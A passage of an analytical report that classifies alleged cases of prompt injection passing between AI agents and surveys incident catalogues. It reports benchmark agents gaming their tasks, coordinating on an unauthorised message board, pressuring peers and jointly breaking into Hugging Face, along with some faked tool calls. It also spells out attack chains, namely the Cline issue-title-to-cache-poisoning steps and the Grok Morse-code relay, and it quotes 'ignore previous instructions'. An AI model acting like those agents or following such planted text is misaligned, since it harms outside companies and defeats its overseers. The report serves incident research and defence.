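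The best evidence against the objection comes from the developer 0xDeployer, who said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hard-coded block on replies from Grok to stop injection from passing between language models. Bankr did not carry the block over when it rewrote the agent. The company had therefore foreseen this route and had once closed it. 0xDeployer was admitting to the loss of a safeguard, and so had little reason to invent the danger it guarded against.

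That still doesn't prove that Bankrbot is a full agent. It might use a model only once per request, to turn the request into a transfer order, without any loop of planning, acting and observing. Even then, a second model would have interpreted Grok's text and its output would have moved the money. That would make Bankrbot much more like the wholesaler's payments agent than a nightly payment script. Bankr's log of how it processed the reply would show whether Bankrbot runs such a loop. On the available evidence, the theft counts as one event with one hop.

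Since the theft, Bankr has put a stronger block on Grok's account and pointed owners to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Its documentation already described lists of approved recipients, and such a list would have stopped the payment whatever Grok wrote.

Bankr reportedly lost about $440,000 later in May, more than twice the highest estimate for the Grok theft. The later date and larger sum make it appear to be a separate event, and the database entry on Grok describes only the transfer of 4 May. Without an account of how the later attacker got in, the loss can't be classed as an injection, let alone one that passed between agents. It should have its own record, with the cause left blank.

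### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports ("issues") in the project's public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue. The issue's title went straight into the second agent's prompt, and that agent could run shell commands.

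The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how a single malicious issue could lead to a malicious release of Cline:

1. The issue's title tells the triage agent to install a "helper" package before it continues. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the repository's build cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub responds by deleting the least recently used entries, including the legitimate ones.
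3. The code writes poisoned entries under the names that Cline's nightly release job looks for.
4. The release job starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the poisoned files and gives up the tokens that Cline uses to publish new versions.

Khan tried the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the payload in every attempt. The second step had become much easier in November 2025, a month before Cline added the triage agent, because GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day.

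Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no proper answer to three further attempts, and published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes of publication, Cline removed the triage agent and began to replace its tokens. Cline acknowledges in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that staff then deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. The next day someone anonymously emailed Khan to say they held working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

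On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. That version included a script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). That is about normal for the package. Another security company, Socket, put its usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, in a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). That works out to about 4,300 in eight hours. The download count may also exceed the number of victims, because one developer may download a package several times and automated build systems download packages too. Microsoft's threat researchers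 saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

The attacker probably got in through prompt injection. Khan found that several nightly release jobs had failed oddly between 31 January and 3 February, and the failures matched the trace left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published. He called the triage agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline explains what an attacker "could" have done with an issue title but does not identify an issue that did it. The database entry is slightly stronger, describing the actor as having "reportedly exploited prompt injection".

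Even if a malicious issue did start the attack, the Cline case fails the second-action test. The triage agent's commands changed a cache, and a conventional release job then loaded files from it without a model reading any text. Neither of the two agents that appear later followed a planted instruction, though their presence makes the case easy to misclassify. Cline's own program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, and the attacker delivered OpenClaw through an ordinary installation script.

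The harm was slight. Users received OpenClaw, which they had not asked for and which can run shell commands. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and described OpenClaw as a legitimate project that posed no security risk. This was most likely a single-agent injection that led to a conventional attack on a software release.

### Binance

Any total of money lost would depend mostly on whether it included the Binance theft, which at $6.3 billion is more than 30,000 times the highest estimate for the Grok theft. Binance has said that its internal AI tooling played a part, but not that anybody injected instructions into the tooling.

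Binance's explanation changed over several days. Its *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October 2026, the day after the theft, suggested that an attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop and used it to reach a service that could submit withdrawals. The update did not mention AI. On 3 November Binance published a longer report, which *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarised as follows. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a job at a nonexistent company, and after several interviews they had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control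 of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions.

AI also appears at the start of the story, which could mislead someone searching by keyword. The first engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool, as Greig (2026) reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) adds that the malware was hidden in an advertisement. The attackers used the popularity of AI tools to get a person to install ordinary malware.

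Injection could only have happened in the step on 20 October. Greig quotes the company as saying the attackers "compromised internal AI tooling", which could mean at least three things. The attackers may have operated the tool from the engineer's computer. They may have altered or replaced the tool, since Greig reports that their access let them swap legitimate tools for malicious ones. Or they may have planted text that the tool then followed. The first reading fits the published sequence best, because the attackers already controlled the computer of someone who presumably had permission to use the tool, so they didn't need to plant text. Nothing in the published accounts specifically supports the third reading.

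The tool could still have been a confused deputy if it had access to the two developers' systems and the engineer did not, because the attackers would then have used its authority as well as his. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that co-CEO Yi He acknowledged the company had loosened some staff permissions during that year's push to adopt AI, but it does not link those permissions to the tool. In any case, giving orders through a stolen account is not prompt injection, because the intruder has not planted instructions in something the tool reads.

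The Binance case therefore passes only the harm test on current evidence. Even proof of injection would not make it a case of injection between agents, because no account mentions a second agent that acted on the first one's output. The tool's log for 20 October is worth finding because it should show whether the instructions came from the engineer's session or from something the tool had read.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

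In July 2026, agents at OpenAI passed tasks to one another and attacked an outside company, with no attacker involved. The case shows how readily agents can act on messages from other agents, and why the planting test needs to stay separate from the other tests.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves the break-in worked. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software through the same package store, and one began leaving messages there by creating folders with long names.

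METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents found this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit evaluator, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, but it paid no fee.

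A few agents acted as organisers. The most prominent one sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that were close to the end of their budgets and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it was "firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss", meaning that the agent had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, would probably be disqualified for it, and so had nothing to lose.

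The attack on Hugging Face spread through the same board. On 10 July one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. After another agent reproduced and posted the trick, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. By the afternoon one of them could run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90 per cent took part.

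Most participants were already trying to cheat, and the messages on the board gave them better means. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and they joined because it might help the shared effort and because they tended to help their "peers". METR also notes that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents. The experiments that sacrificed an agent's own task are the strongest sign that messages changed agents' aims, because those agents worked against the score they had set out to win.

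The case clearly meets the tests for a second action and for harm, because agents acted on what other agents sent and intruders entered a real company's systems. It fails the test for planting, since METR describes no outsider who wrote to the board. Treating the organiser as an outsider, on the grounds that nobody had given it authority over the other agents, would make nearly every message count as planted text and would merge two problems that need different remedies. A firm can try to keep strangers' text away from its agents, but that would not have helped here. The closest category in the counting rule is an accident without an attacker, although "accident" understates a break-in that hundreds of agents worked on together.

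The figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time. At least 96 of the transcripts also contain tool calls that the agents faked, apparently as small tests. These problems don't put the verdict in doubt, because the verdict doesn't depend on whether 600 or 800 agents took part.

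METR adds that researchers had seen these models set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and that other companies' agents have done so too. More such cases are therefore likely to turn up. They will also fail the planting test unless an outsider has found the board and written to it.

### Moltbook

There is little evidence that injection between agents has caused harm on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, although the platform looks ideal for it. Shapira and colleagues' fake system notice came closest to a test, but it never reached a second agent because the first refused to post it. No well-documented case is known in which an agent on Moltbook obeyed another agent's planted instruction and somebody lost money, data or anything else.

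One refusal is weak evidence that a platform is safe when many different models read its posts. Any harm would also occur off the platform, for instance in the email account of someone whose agent read a post, and that person might never connect the harm with the post.

Moltbook also complicates the counting rule. Suppose someone tells their own agent to post a malicious notice, and a second person's agent reads it and sends out its owner's files. Two agents handled the text, but the first was only the attacker's tool, much like an email program. Only the second agent was tricked, so this is a single-agent injection. It would count as an injection passed between agents if the second agent reposted the notice and a third agent acted on the repost. A count of malicious posts on Moltbook is a count of attempts, most of which would deceive only one agent even if they worked.

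### Findings from security researchers

Two of the security findings described earlier come closer than Moltbook. In the live repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, planted text worked on the triage agent but apparently never reached the second agent, which makes it a near miss. Pillar Security demonstrated an attack on a replica of that repository, and AppOmni demonstrated one on ServiceNow.

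Ash's email to Flux, from Shapira and colleagues' project, fails the second-action test because nothing shows that Flux acted on it.

In the table below, "confidence" means confidence in the verdict, not in every detail. It can be high even for a case with large gaps, if none of them could change the verdict. For Grok, the remaining doubt comes from the missing post and from Bankrbot's design. For Binance, the company could overturn the verdict by publishing the AI tool's logs.

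| Case | Planting | Following | Second action | Harm | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Yes, if the attacker counts as an outsider to the wallet | Yes | Yes, if Bankrbot is an agent | Yes, partly repaid | Incident | Fairly high |
| Later Bankr loss, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported | None possible yet | None |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probable | Probable | No | Yes, slight | Single-agent injection | High that no second agent followed an instruction; moderate that injection was the way in |
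| Binance, October 2026 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Yes | Theft with stolen access | Moderate |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No planted text to follow | Yes | Yes | Accident without an attacker | High |
| Moltbook, fake system notice | Yes, by researchers | No | No | No | Attempt, in a test | High for this test; low for the platform as a whole |
| Google's repository, live | Yes | Yes | No sign of it | No | Near miss | Moderate |
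| Google's repository, replica | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Yes | No | Demonstrated attack | High |
| ServiceNow | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Yes | No | Demonstrated attack | High |
| Ash and Flux | Yes, by researchers | Yes | Not shown | No | Demonstration that stopped short of a second agent | Moderate |

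## Searching the incident catalogues

Most of the cases judged so far drew wide attention when they became public. Less prominent ones may be recorded in the catalogues of AI failures that companies, researchers and public bodies maintain. None of these catalogues has a category for prompt injection passed between agents, so anyone looking for such cases has to search under other labels and then apply the four tests by hand.

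### Two general catalogues

The AI Incident Database groups published reports, such as news articles and researchers' posts, into numbered incidents, one for each event. Editors write a short description of each incident and list the "entities" involved, meaning the developers, deployers, AI systems and injured parties.

The AI Incident Database's entity page for *AI agent systems* is the closest thing to an agent filter. It lists very different events, including a Chinese state-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage, a coding agent's deletion of a company's production database, several attacks that models made on real companies during tests, and the Cline, Binance and Hugging Face cases. The Grok theft also appears on the database's page for *AI agent system developers*. Neither page separates attacks from accidents, or single-agent incidents from multi-agent ones.

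The AI Incident Database also suggests similar incidents, but it matches them by wording, so the links don't lead from one injection to another. For the Grok theft, it suggests the 2016 hack of the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, along with a badly balanced video game and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. For Cline, it suggests a copyright dispute, an image generator's stereotypes and YouTube's climate misinformation.

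Keyword searches can also miss incidents. The term "prompt injection" appears in the description of the Cline case, but for the Grok theft it appears only in one of the two news reports attached to the entry. A search therefore has to cover the attached reports, and it should include words such as "relay", "translate" and "tricked".

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles automatically, and an AI system writes each entry's summary and the reason for classing the event as an incident or a hazard. Coverage is wide, but some entries describe no event. *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is about malicious prompt injections in general and names no victim. *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) draws on a report that 32 per cent of organisations had suffered breaches through APIs, the interfaces that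 programs use to exchange data. According to the entry's own rationale, the article reports no specific incident.

Other entries record demonstrations as harm. The OECD's *PromptFix Attacks Expose Critical Vulnerabilities in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) covers tests in which AI browsers made unauthorised purchases. The entry classes them as an incident on the grounds that they showed "realized harm", but under the four tests they are demonstrated attacks. The monitor is useful for finding leads, but its totals can't serve as a count of incidents.

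### The Grok theft in two records

The Grok theft appears in both catalogues, so it shows what each one preserves about a chain of agents.

| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the entry | A named editor | An AI system |
| Sources | Two attached news reports | Linked news articles |
| How the attack worked | The attacker reportedly sent an NFT to the wallet, then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and relay it to Bankrbot | A Morse code prompt tricked Grok and Bankrbot |
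| "Prompt injection" | Only in an attached report | In the title and the rationale |
| AI systems | Grok, Bankrbot and nine other names, including "Blockchain networks" | Two task labels, one for chatbots and one for "goal-driven organisation" |
| Companies | xAI and Bankr | None listed |
| Attacker | Listed among the deployers | Mentioned in the summary |
| Who suffered harm | Token holders and wallet owners | Consumers |
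| Type of harm | No label in the main entry | Economic or property; reputational |
| After the theft | The recipient reportedly sold the tokens, and linked funds were later returned or converted | Nothing |
| Incident or hazard | No such distinction | Incident, because the theft harmed property |
| Which agent passed text to which | In the description only | Not stated |

The last row matters most. Someone who reads the AI Incident Database description can work out that Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, but no filter captures this. The OECD summary names both agents, but its rationale describes only one AI system, linked to a wallet, that misinterpreted a user's input, so anyone classifying the theft from the rationale would record a single-agent injection.

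The list of deployers is also misleading. It includes the attacker's X account alongside Bankr, and the Cline entry likewise lists "threat actors" with the company, so readers cannot use the deployer field to separate the firm that ran an agent from the person who abused it. The OECD record is better on harm, since a user can at least look for economic losses.

### METR, ATLAS and CVE records

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a list of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. An AI agent searched the public documents. Of the 24 cases from those documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models. METR leaves out cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

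METR scores each case for deception and overreach, and visitors can filter the cases by source and model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. An agent that mistakes a stranger's text for a genuine instruction has not knowingly exceeded its scope, so most injections fall outside the list. The list is more useful for finding agents that misbehave together without an attacker.

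MITRE ATLAS is mainly a vocabulary of techniques for attacking AI systems, rather than a list of events. Several incident catalogues tag their records with its technique names, so the names are most useful as search terms in those catalogues. MITRE also runs a scheme for reporting AI incidents, but Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that it covers AI systems in general and doesn't address the features peculiar to agents.

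A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a product. Pustozerova and colleagues list several that involve agents, including EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A CVE record can help show how an attack could have worked, but not whether anybody used the flaw. One number may correspond to no victims or to thousands.

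Chains fit the CVE system poorly because the fault may not lie in any one product. Suppose the wholesaler bought the mail agent from one company and the payments agent from another. The first summarises emails and the second pays invoices, as advertised, so each vendor may say it has no flaw to register. ServiceNow similarly told AppOmni that its agents were behaving as intended. CVE records are best searched by product name, once a chain is already suspected.

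### The Agent Incident Registry

The most useful catalogue for this purpose is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026. It separates realised harm from demonstrations and lets a record carry several labels. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including CVE advisories, court records and press reports, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records. The team kept another 52 leads in quarantine because it could not retrieve a source to support them.

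Each record is classed by how the event became public. "In the wild" means an observed attack, misuse or campaign, and "safety failure" means that no adversary supplied the trigger. The right-hand columns of the table cover only events in which a generative AI agent itself acted, which excludes events such as robot accidents and thefts of data from an AI company.

| Class | All records | With realised harm | Generative agent acted | With realised harm |
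|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Responsible disclosures, in which researchers report a flaw, are the largest class, so the total depends heavily on how much researchers publish. These disclosures almost never involve harm. One security site, embracethered.com, accounts for 75 of the 336 records in the narrower group but none of the 81 with realised harm.

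A search for real attacks should start from the realised-harm label and ignore the class, because searching only the in-the-wild class would miss some of them. AIR-2026-0036, one of the two disclosures with the realised-harm label, concerns an exposed release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised software package. This is almost certainly the Cline case, which began as a researcher's disclosure and seems to have stayed in that class after the attack.

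The public website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* has filters for realised harm and for "attack surface", the part of a system involved in the event. One of the 12 surfaces is the multi-agent system. A record can have several surfaces, so a theft like Grok's could appear under both chatbots and multi-agent systems. The multi-agent surface covers more than prompt injection. It could also include two agents accidentally corrupting each other's work, or a laboratory attack on a developer's toolkit. Someone counting injections between agents therefore has to read the records under this surface rather than rely on their total.

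On the website, "verified" means that the team has checked that a source exists and quoted a sentence from it. Kumar and colleagues explain that this shows only that the source made the claim. One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

The authors also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and Enkrypt AI holds the copyright in the registry. A company selling such products gains from a long list of threats, which could have influenced which leads the team pursued and how it settled doubtful cases. The strict definition of harm works against exaggeration, since it leaves 303 of the 487 records without a victim. Readers can also follow each record to its source, though they need Enkrypt AI's permission to reuse the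 dataset.

### What the OWASP codes find

The registry also maps its records to the ten agent risks published by OWASP (2025), an organisation known for its lists of software security risks. ASI07 (insecure communication between agents) and ASI08 (cascading failures) seem well suited to this search. Users can select records by code in the registry's export.

Kumar and colleagues assign ASI07 when an attacker injects, spoofs, replays, intercepts or alters a message on its way between agents. In the Grok theft, Grok wrote the reply itself and Bankrbot received it unchanged, so a strict coder would not assign ASI07, though one who reads "injects" broadly might.

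OWASP's summary points towards the strict reading, since its example for ASI07 is spoofed messages that misdirect clusters of agents. The usual defences also point that way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists among them digital signatures and one-time numbers that stop an attacker from resending an old message. Neither would have stopped Bankrbot from obeying a genuine reply from Grok's account.

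ASI08 applies when a fault spreads beyond its origin to other agents, sessions or workflows. The Grok theft arguably fits, but so does a software error that one agent passes to ten others without an attacker. Searchers could easily overlook ASI03, which covers the abuse of identities and privileges. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* puts abuse in delegation chains under that code, and a confused deputy fits better there than under ASI07. The first step of any injection also matches ASI01, the hijacking of an agent's goal.

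A careful search should therefore include all four codes, which will return a large share of the registry. Their totals can't be added, because the 451 records within OWASP's scope average 2.14 codes each. Fixed rules assigned the codes for 175 records that no curator had already labelled, and a search can miss a case just because its source used different words.

A query can show only what the registry contains, and Kumar and colleagues warn in the paper against using their code counts to judge how common a category is. On the website, Enkrypt AI is less cautious and offers "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" as an example of a claim that a query can settle.

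### ROGUE-AI's catalogue

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that catalogues incident reports and also rebuilds incidents offline to test whether the reported cause produces the reported harm.

AI agents ran six rounds of web searches and found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Other agents then compared each one with the most detailed source they could open. They had to correct 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. After the team removed events in which the agent had not chosen the harmful action, or that would need model training to reproduce, 199 were left. (The registry's 199 responsible disclosures are an unrelated figure.)

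Of the 199, 72 caused harm in the wild. The team classified 62 of those as having no attacker and attributed only two to prompt injection. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products.

Wang and colleagues do not name the two injections in their paper. The first place to look is their online list of incidents, which gives the source for each one. The Grok theft is the obvious candidate, because the team rebuilt it and it caused a real loss. Cline is another, if the team accepted that injection was how the attacker got in. But the Grok theft might instead be labelled "manipulation", a separate cause in the catalogue for cases in which a person or an agent persuades another agent in conversation. The only entry under that cause is a payments incident.

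The figure of two is also fragile because AI models assigned the labels. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first answers, and it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them and on the cause in 55. Six disagreements about attackers would hardly affect the figure of 62, but relabelling two or three incidents could double the number of injections or reduce it to zero. An author checked 30 incidents randomly sampled from the catalogue and agreed with the adversary and cause labels in all of them. This is reassuring about the labels in general, but a sample that small probably contained neither of the two injections.

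A search for chains has a different problem. Each incident has exactly one "setting", such as coding, payments or multi-agent, so a chain of coding agents may be filed under coding. Of the eight incidents with the multi-agent setting, three came from untrusted instructions, the cause that includes prompt injection. Another three came from agents that overreached their goals, one from unchecked authority and one from disregard of an instruction.

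Another 79 incidents with untrusted instructions have other settings, and some of them may involve chains:

| Setting | Incidents from untrusted instructions |
|---|---|
| Coding | 27 |
| Enterprise | 15 |
| Browser | 12 |
| Tool ecosystem | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 9 |
| Payments and trading | 4 |
| Multi-agent | 3 |
| Customer-facing | 2 |
| Cloud operations | 1 |

A labeller could reasonably put the Grok theft under payments and the flaw in Google's repository under coding, even though one agent in that repository could trigger another. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow is probably a chain hidden under another label. Wang and colleagues appear to have rebuilt it with their prompt-injection exploits on enterprise and assistant agents, not in their multi-agent simulation. The three incidents labelled multi-agent are therefore a starting point, and someone would have to read all 82 incidents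 to count the chains.

### Rebuilding the incidents

News reports usually attribute an incident to a specific cause, such as a hidden instruction or a shared database. ROGUE-AI tests that explanation by building two versions of the event that differ only in the suspected cause. For the wholesaler, one version would have the stranger's line in the email, and the other, called a matched control, would have harmless text of the same length in the same place. Models then run both versions, and a program checks the account's ledger to see whether any money moved. The agents' own reports don't count, because agents often misreport what they did.

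For a given model, the effect of the cause is

τ = Pr(harm | cause present) − Pr(harm | cause removed).

If the payments agent pays the stranger in 6 of 15 runs with the line and in no runs without it, the estimate of τ is 0.4. The control runs, which omit the line, are needed because some tasks lead to harm even without the suspected cause. A replication counts as "supported" if the difference between the two rates passes a statistical test, "suggestive" if harm occurred but the difference did not pass, and "not reproduced" if no run caused harm.

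The team made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran them on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main runs, 32 replications were supported, 23 were suggestive and 51 did not reproduce. The other two caused harm but had no control runs. The models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the cause present and in at most 1 per cent of control runs.

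An unusually high share of the multi-agent replications were supported, at seven of nine. Harm in this simulation generally meant that a privileged agent had acted for an outsider, which is close to the confused deputy problem. In one replication, which involved sending account balances out of a shared workspace, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 20 of 30 repeated runs and in none of 60 controls. Asking for the same figures as an attachment could evade a filter that scanned messages for balances.

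Three of the multi-agent replications contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that their source reports lacked. The harm still occurred when the team removed the sentence, so it doesn't explain the result. The more serious limitation is that most of the eight multi-agent incidents did not come from untrusted instructions. The result of seven out of nine is therefore good evidence that failures in groups of agents recur, but much weaker evidence that planted text passes between them.

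In the main runs, 11 of the 12 prompt-injection replications failed, and the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions for which the team kept suitable logs, so some of the failures are not evidence that the models resisted it. A replication with no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true harm rate as high as about 20 per cent.

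Some replications failed because they left out details of the original product. In several reported exploits, the product automatically displayed an image, and loading that image sent data to the attacker. A replication without this feature can't reproduce the theft even if the model follows the injected instructions. After the team added such details, five of the eight exploits it retried worked on the older model GPT-4.1-mini. The ServiceNow exploit was one of the five and caused harm in at least five of ten sessions. The team never reproduced EchoLeak, and in the later EchoLeak runs Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted requests as attacks and refused them.

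Wang and colleagues reproduced the Grok relay only with Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and weaker model than the five in their main runs. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that current models no longer make this mistake, since none of the five was Grok. The attacker's original post is gone and nobody has published Bankrbot's exact instructions, so a replication has to guess at two of the things most likely to affect the outcome. A stronger model in Grok's place would also not necessarily have prevented the theft, because translating Morse code is a legitimate request and much of the theft depended on Bankrbot treating a public reply as a payment order.

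ROGUE-AI also reproduced the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. The team ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and gave half of them a task they could not finish because another agent had the key they needed. A configuration file listed a shared message board. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first within 62 seconds of the start. When the same line of the file listed a read-only site instead, none of 70 agents did. In a larger run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 still posted, though that run's prompt also had an extra sentence about scoring. No agent with a key opened the board, so the experiment shows how agents start to coordinate but not how one gets another to act.

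### Why the totals differ

Available counts of AI agent incidents include 44, 199, 487 and more than 7,000. The largest comes from *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index that covers generative AI as well as agents. Each entry has a severity rating and, where they apply, OWASP codes and a CVE number. The main table has no column for realised harm.

| Catalogue | Entries | What gets in | Closest filter for a chain |
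|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbers above 1,800 | Events of any kind with published reports | Agent entity pages |
| OECD monitor | Grows automatically | News about incidents and hazards | None |
| METR's list | 44 | Agents that knowingly defied users | None |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Disclosed events with agent-specific mechanisms | Multi-agent surface; OWASP codes |
| ROGUE-AI | 199 | Harm or attacks that involved an agent's action | Multi-agent setting |
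| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Over 7,000 | Disclosed security incidents | OWASP codes |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one entry. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had attacked real companies during its cybersecurity evaluations. The AI Incident Database lists this disclosure as three incidents, each with 16 reports. The Agent Incident Registry allows a single record to cover a whole campaign. The number of reports per entry mainly reflects publicity. The espionage case has 34 reports and the Grok theft has two.

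The catalogues also differ in their balance of attacks and accidents. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of 72 harmful incidents in the wild had no attacker. In the registry's narrower group, attacks and misuse in the wild account for 44 harmful records and safety failures for 34. Some of the gap comes from differences in scope. ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and puts attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, whereas the registry includes misuse. The registry also goes back to 2022, and the version Kumar and colleagues analysed ends in early September 2026. The remaining gap may reflect different sources and labels, and it is large enough that neither ratio can be treated as a fact about agents in general.

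### A workable order of search

The quickest reliable method is to read the harmful records in the Agent Incident Registry rather than rely on filters. There were 184 in early September 2026, which would take about 15 hours at five minutes each. The 81 in which a generative agent acted are the best place to start and would take less than seven hours. The test for each record is whether one agent's output became another agent's input, regardless of the record's surface or code.

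The next records to search are ROGUE-AI's 82 incidents from untrusted instructions and the single manipulation case. Many will duplicate records in the registry. The AI Incident Database is worth downloading in full so that the attached reports can be searched for pairs of agents, since the editors' descriptions omit useful terms. The OECD monitor can then supply recent events that the other catalogues have not processed. Every lead from it needs checking against an original source, and CVE records can help explain how the attack worked.

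An investigator should record each rejected case and the test it failed. Otherwise someone else will find the Binance theft under "AI agent systems" and count it again.

### What no search will find

These catalogues all depend on somebody making an event public. If the wholesaler lost £4,000, the owner would probably call the bank, and the bank would probably record a fraudulent payment. Nobody would publish a news article or a researcher's post, or assign a CVE number. The event would also go unreported if the owner never learned that an agent had read the stranger's email.

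Some victims and vendors are far more visible than others. ROGUE-AI's catalogue contains 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products and 50 involving OpenAI's, partly because these companies have many users and publish incidents from their own tests. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and relied on English summaries for some events outside English-speaking countries. They also note that sources rarely report the controls that worked, so the catalogue is likely to contain fewer near misses than thefts, even if near misses happen more often.

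Harmful injections might nonetheless really be rare. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen credentials, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. Whoever robbed Binance, for example, used a fake job interview. But a hidden line in an email also costs little, and some of the research they cite dates from 2023, before companies let many agents spend money. We can't tell from the catalogues whether criminals seldom use these injections or victims seldom recognise them.

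## Estimating how often it happens

A rate of incidents per task or per hop would help show whether harmful injections between agents are rare or just go unnoticed. Security companies published several figures resembling such rates in 2026, but nearly all count planted text, which harms nobody until an agent follows it. None measures what happens when one agent passes the text to another.

### Planted text on the web

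Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) made the most careful count of prompt injections on public web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches across 1.2 billion addresses, but more than half were innocent, such as tutorials about prompt injection. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

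That figure isn't the chance that an agent will meet planted text, because agents don't open pages at random, and the rate was lower on the 10,000 most popular sites. About 45 per cent of the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page, and three of the four page formats that the researchers tested leave headers out. The figure could also be too low, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised or foreign-language instructions, and a site can hide planted text from visitors that don't look like AI agents.

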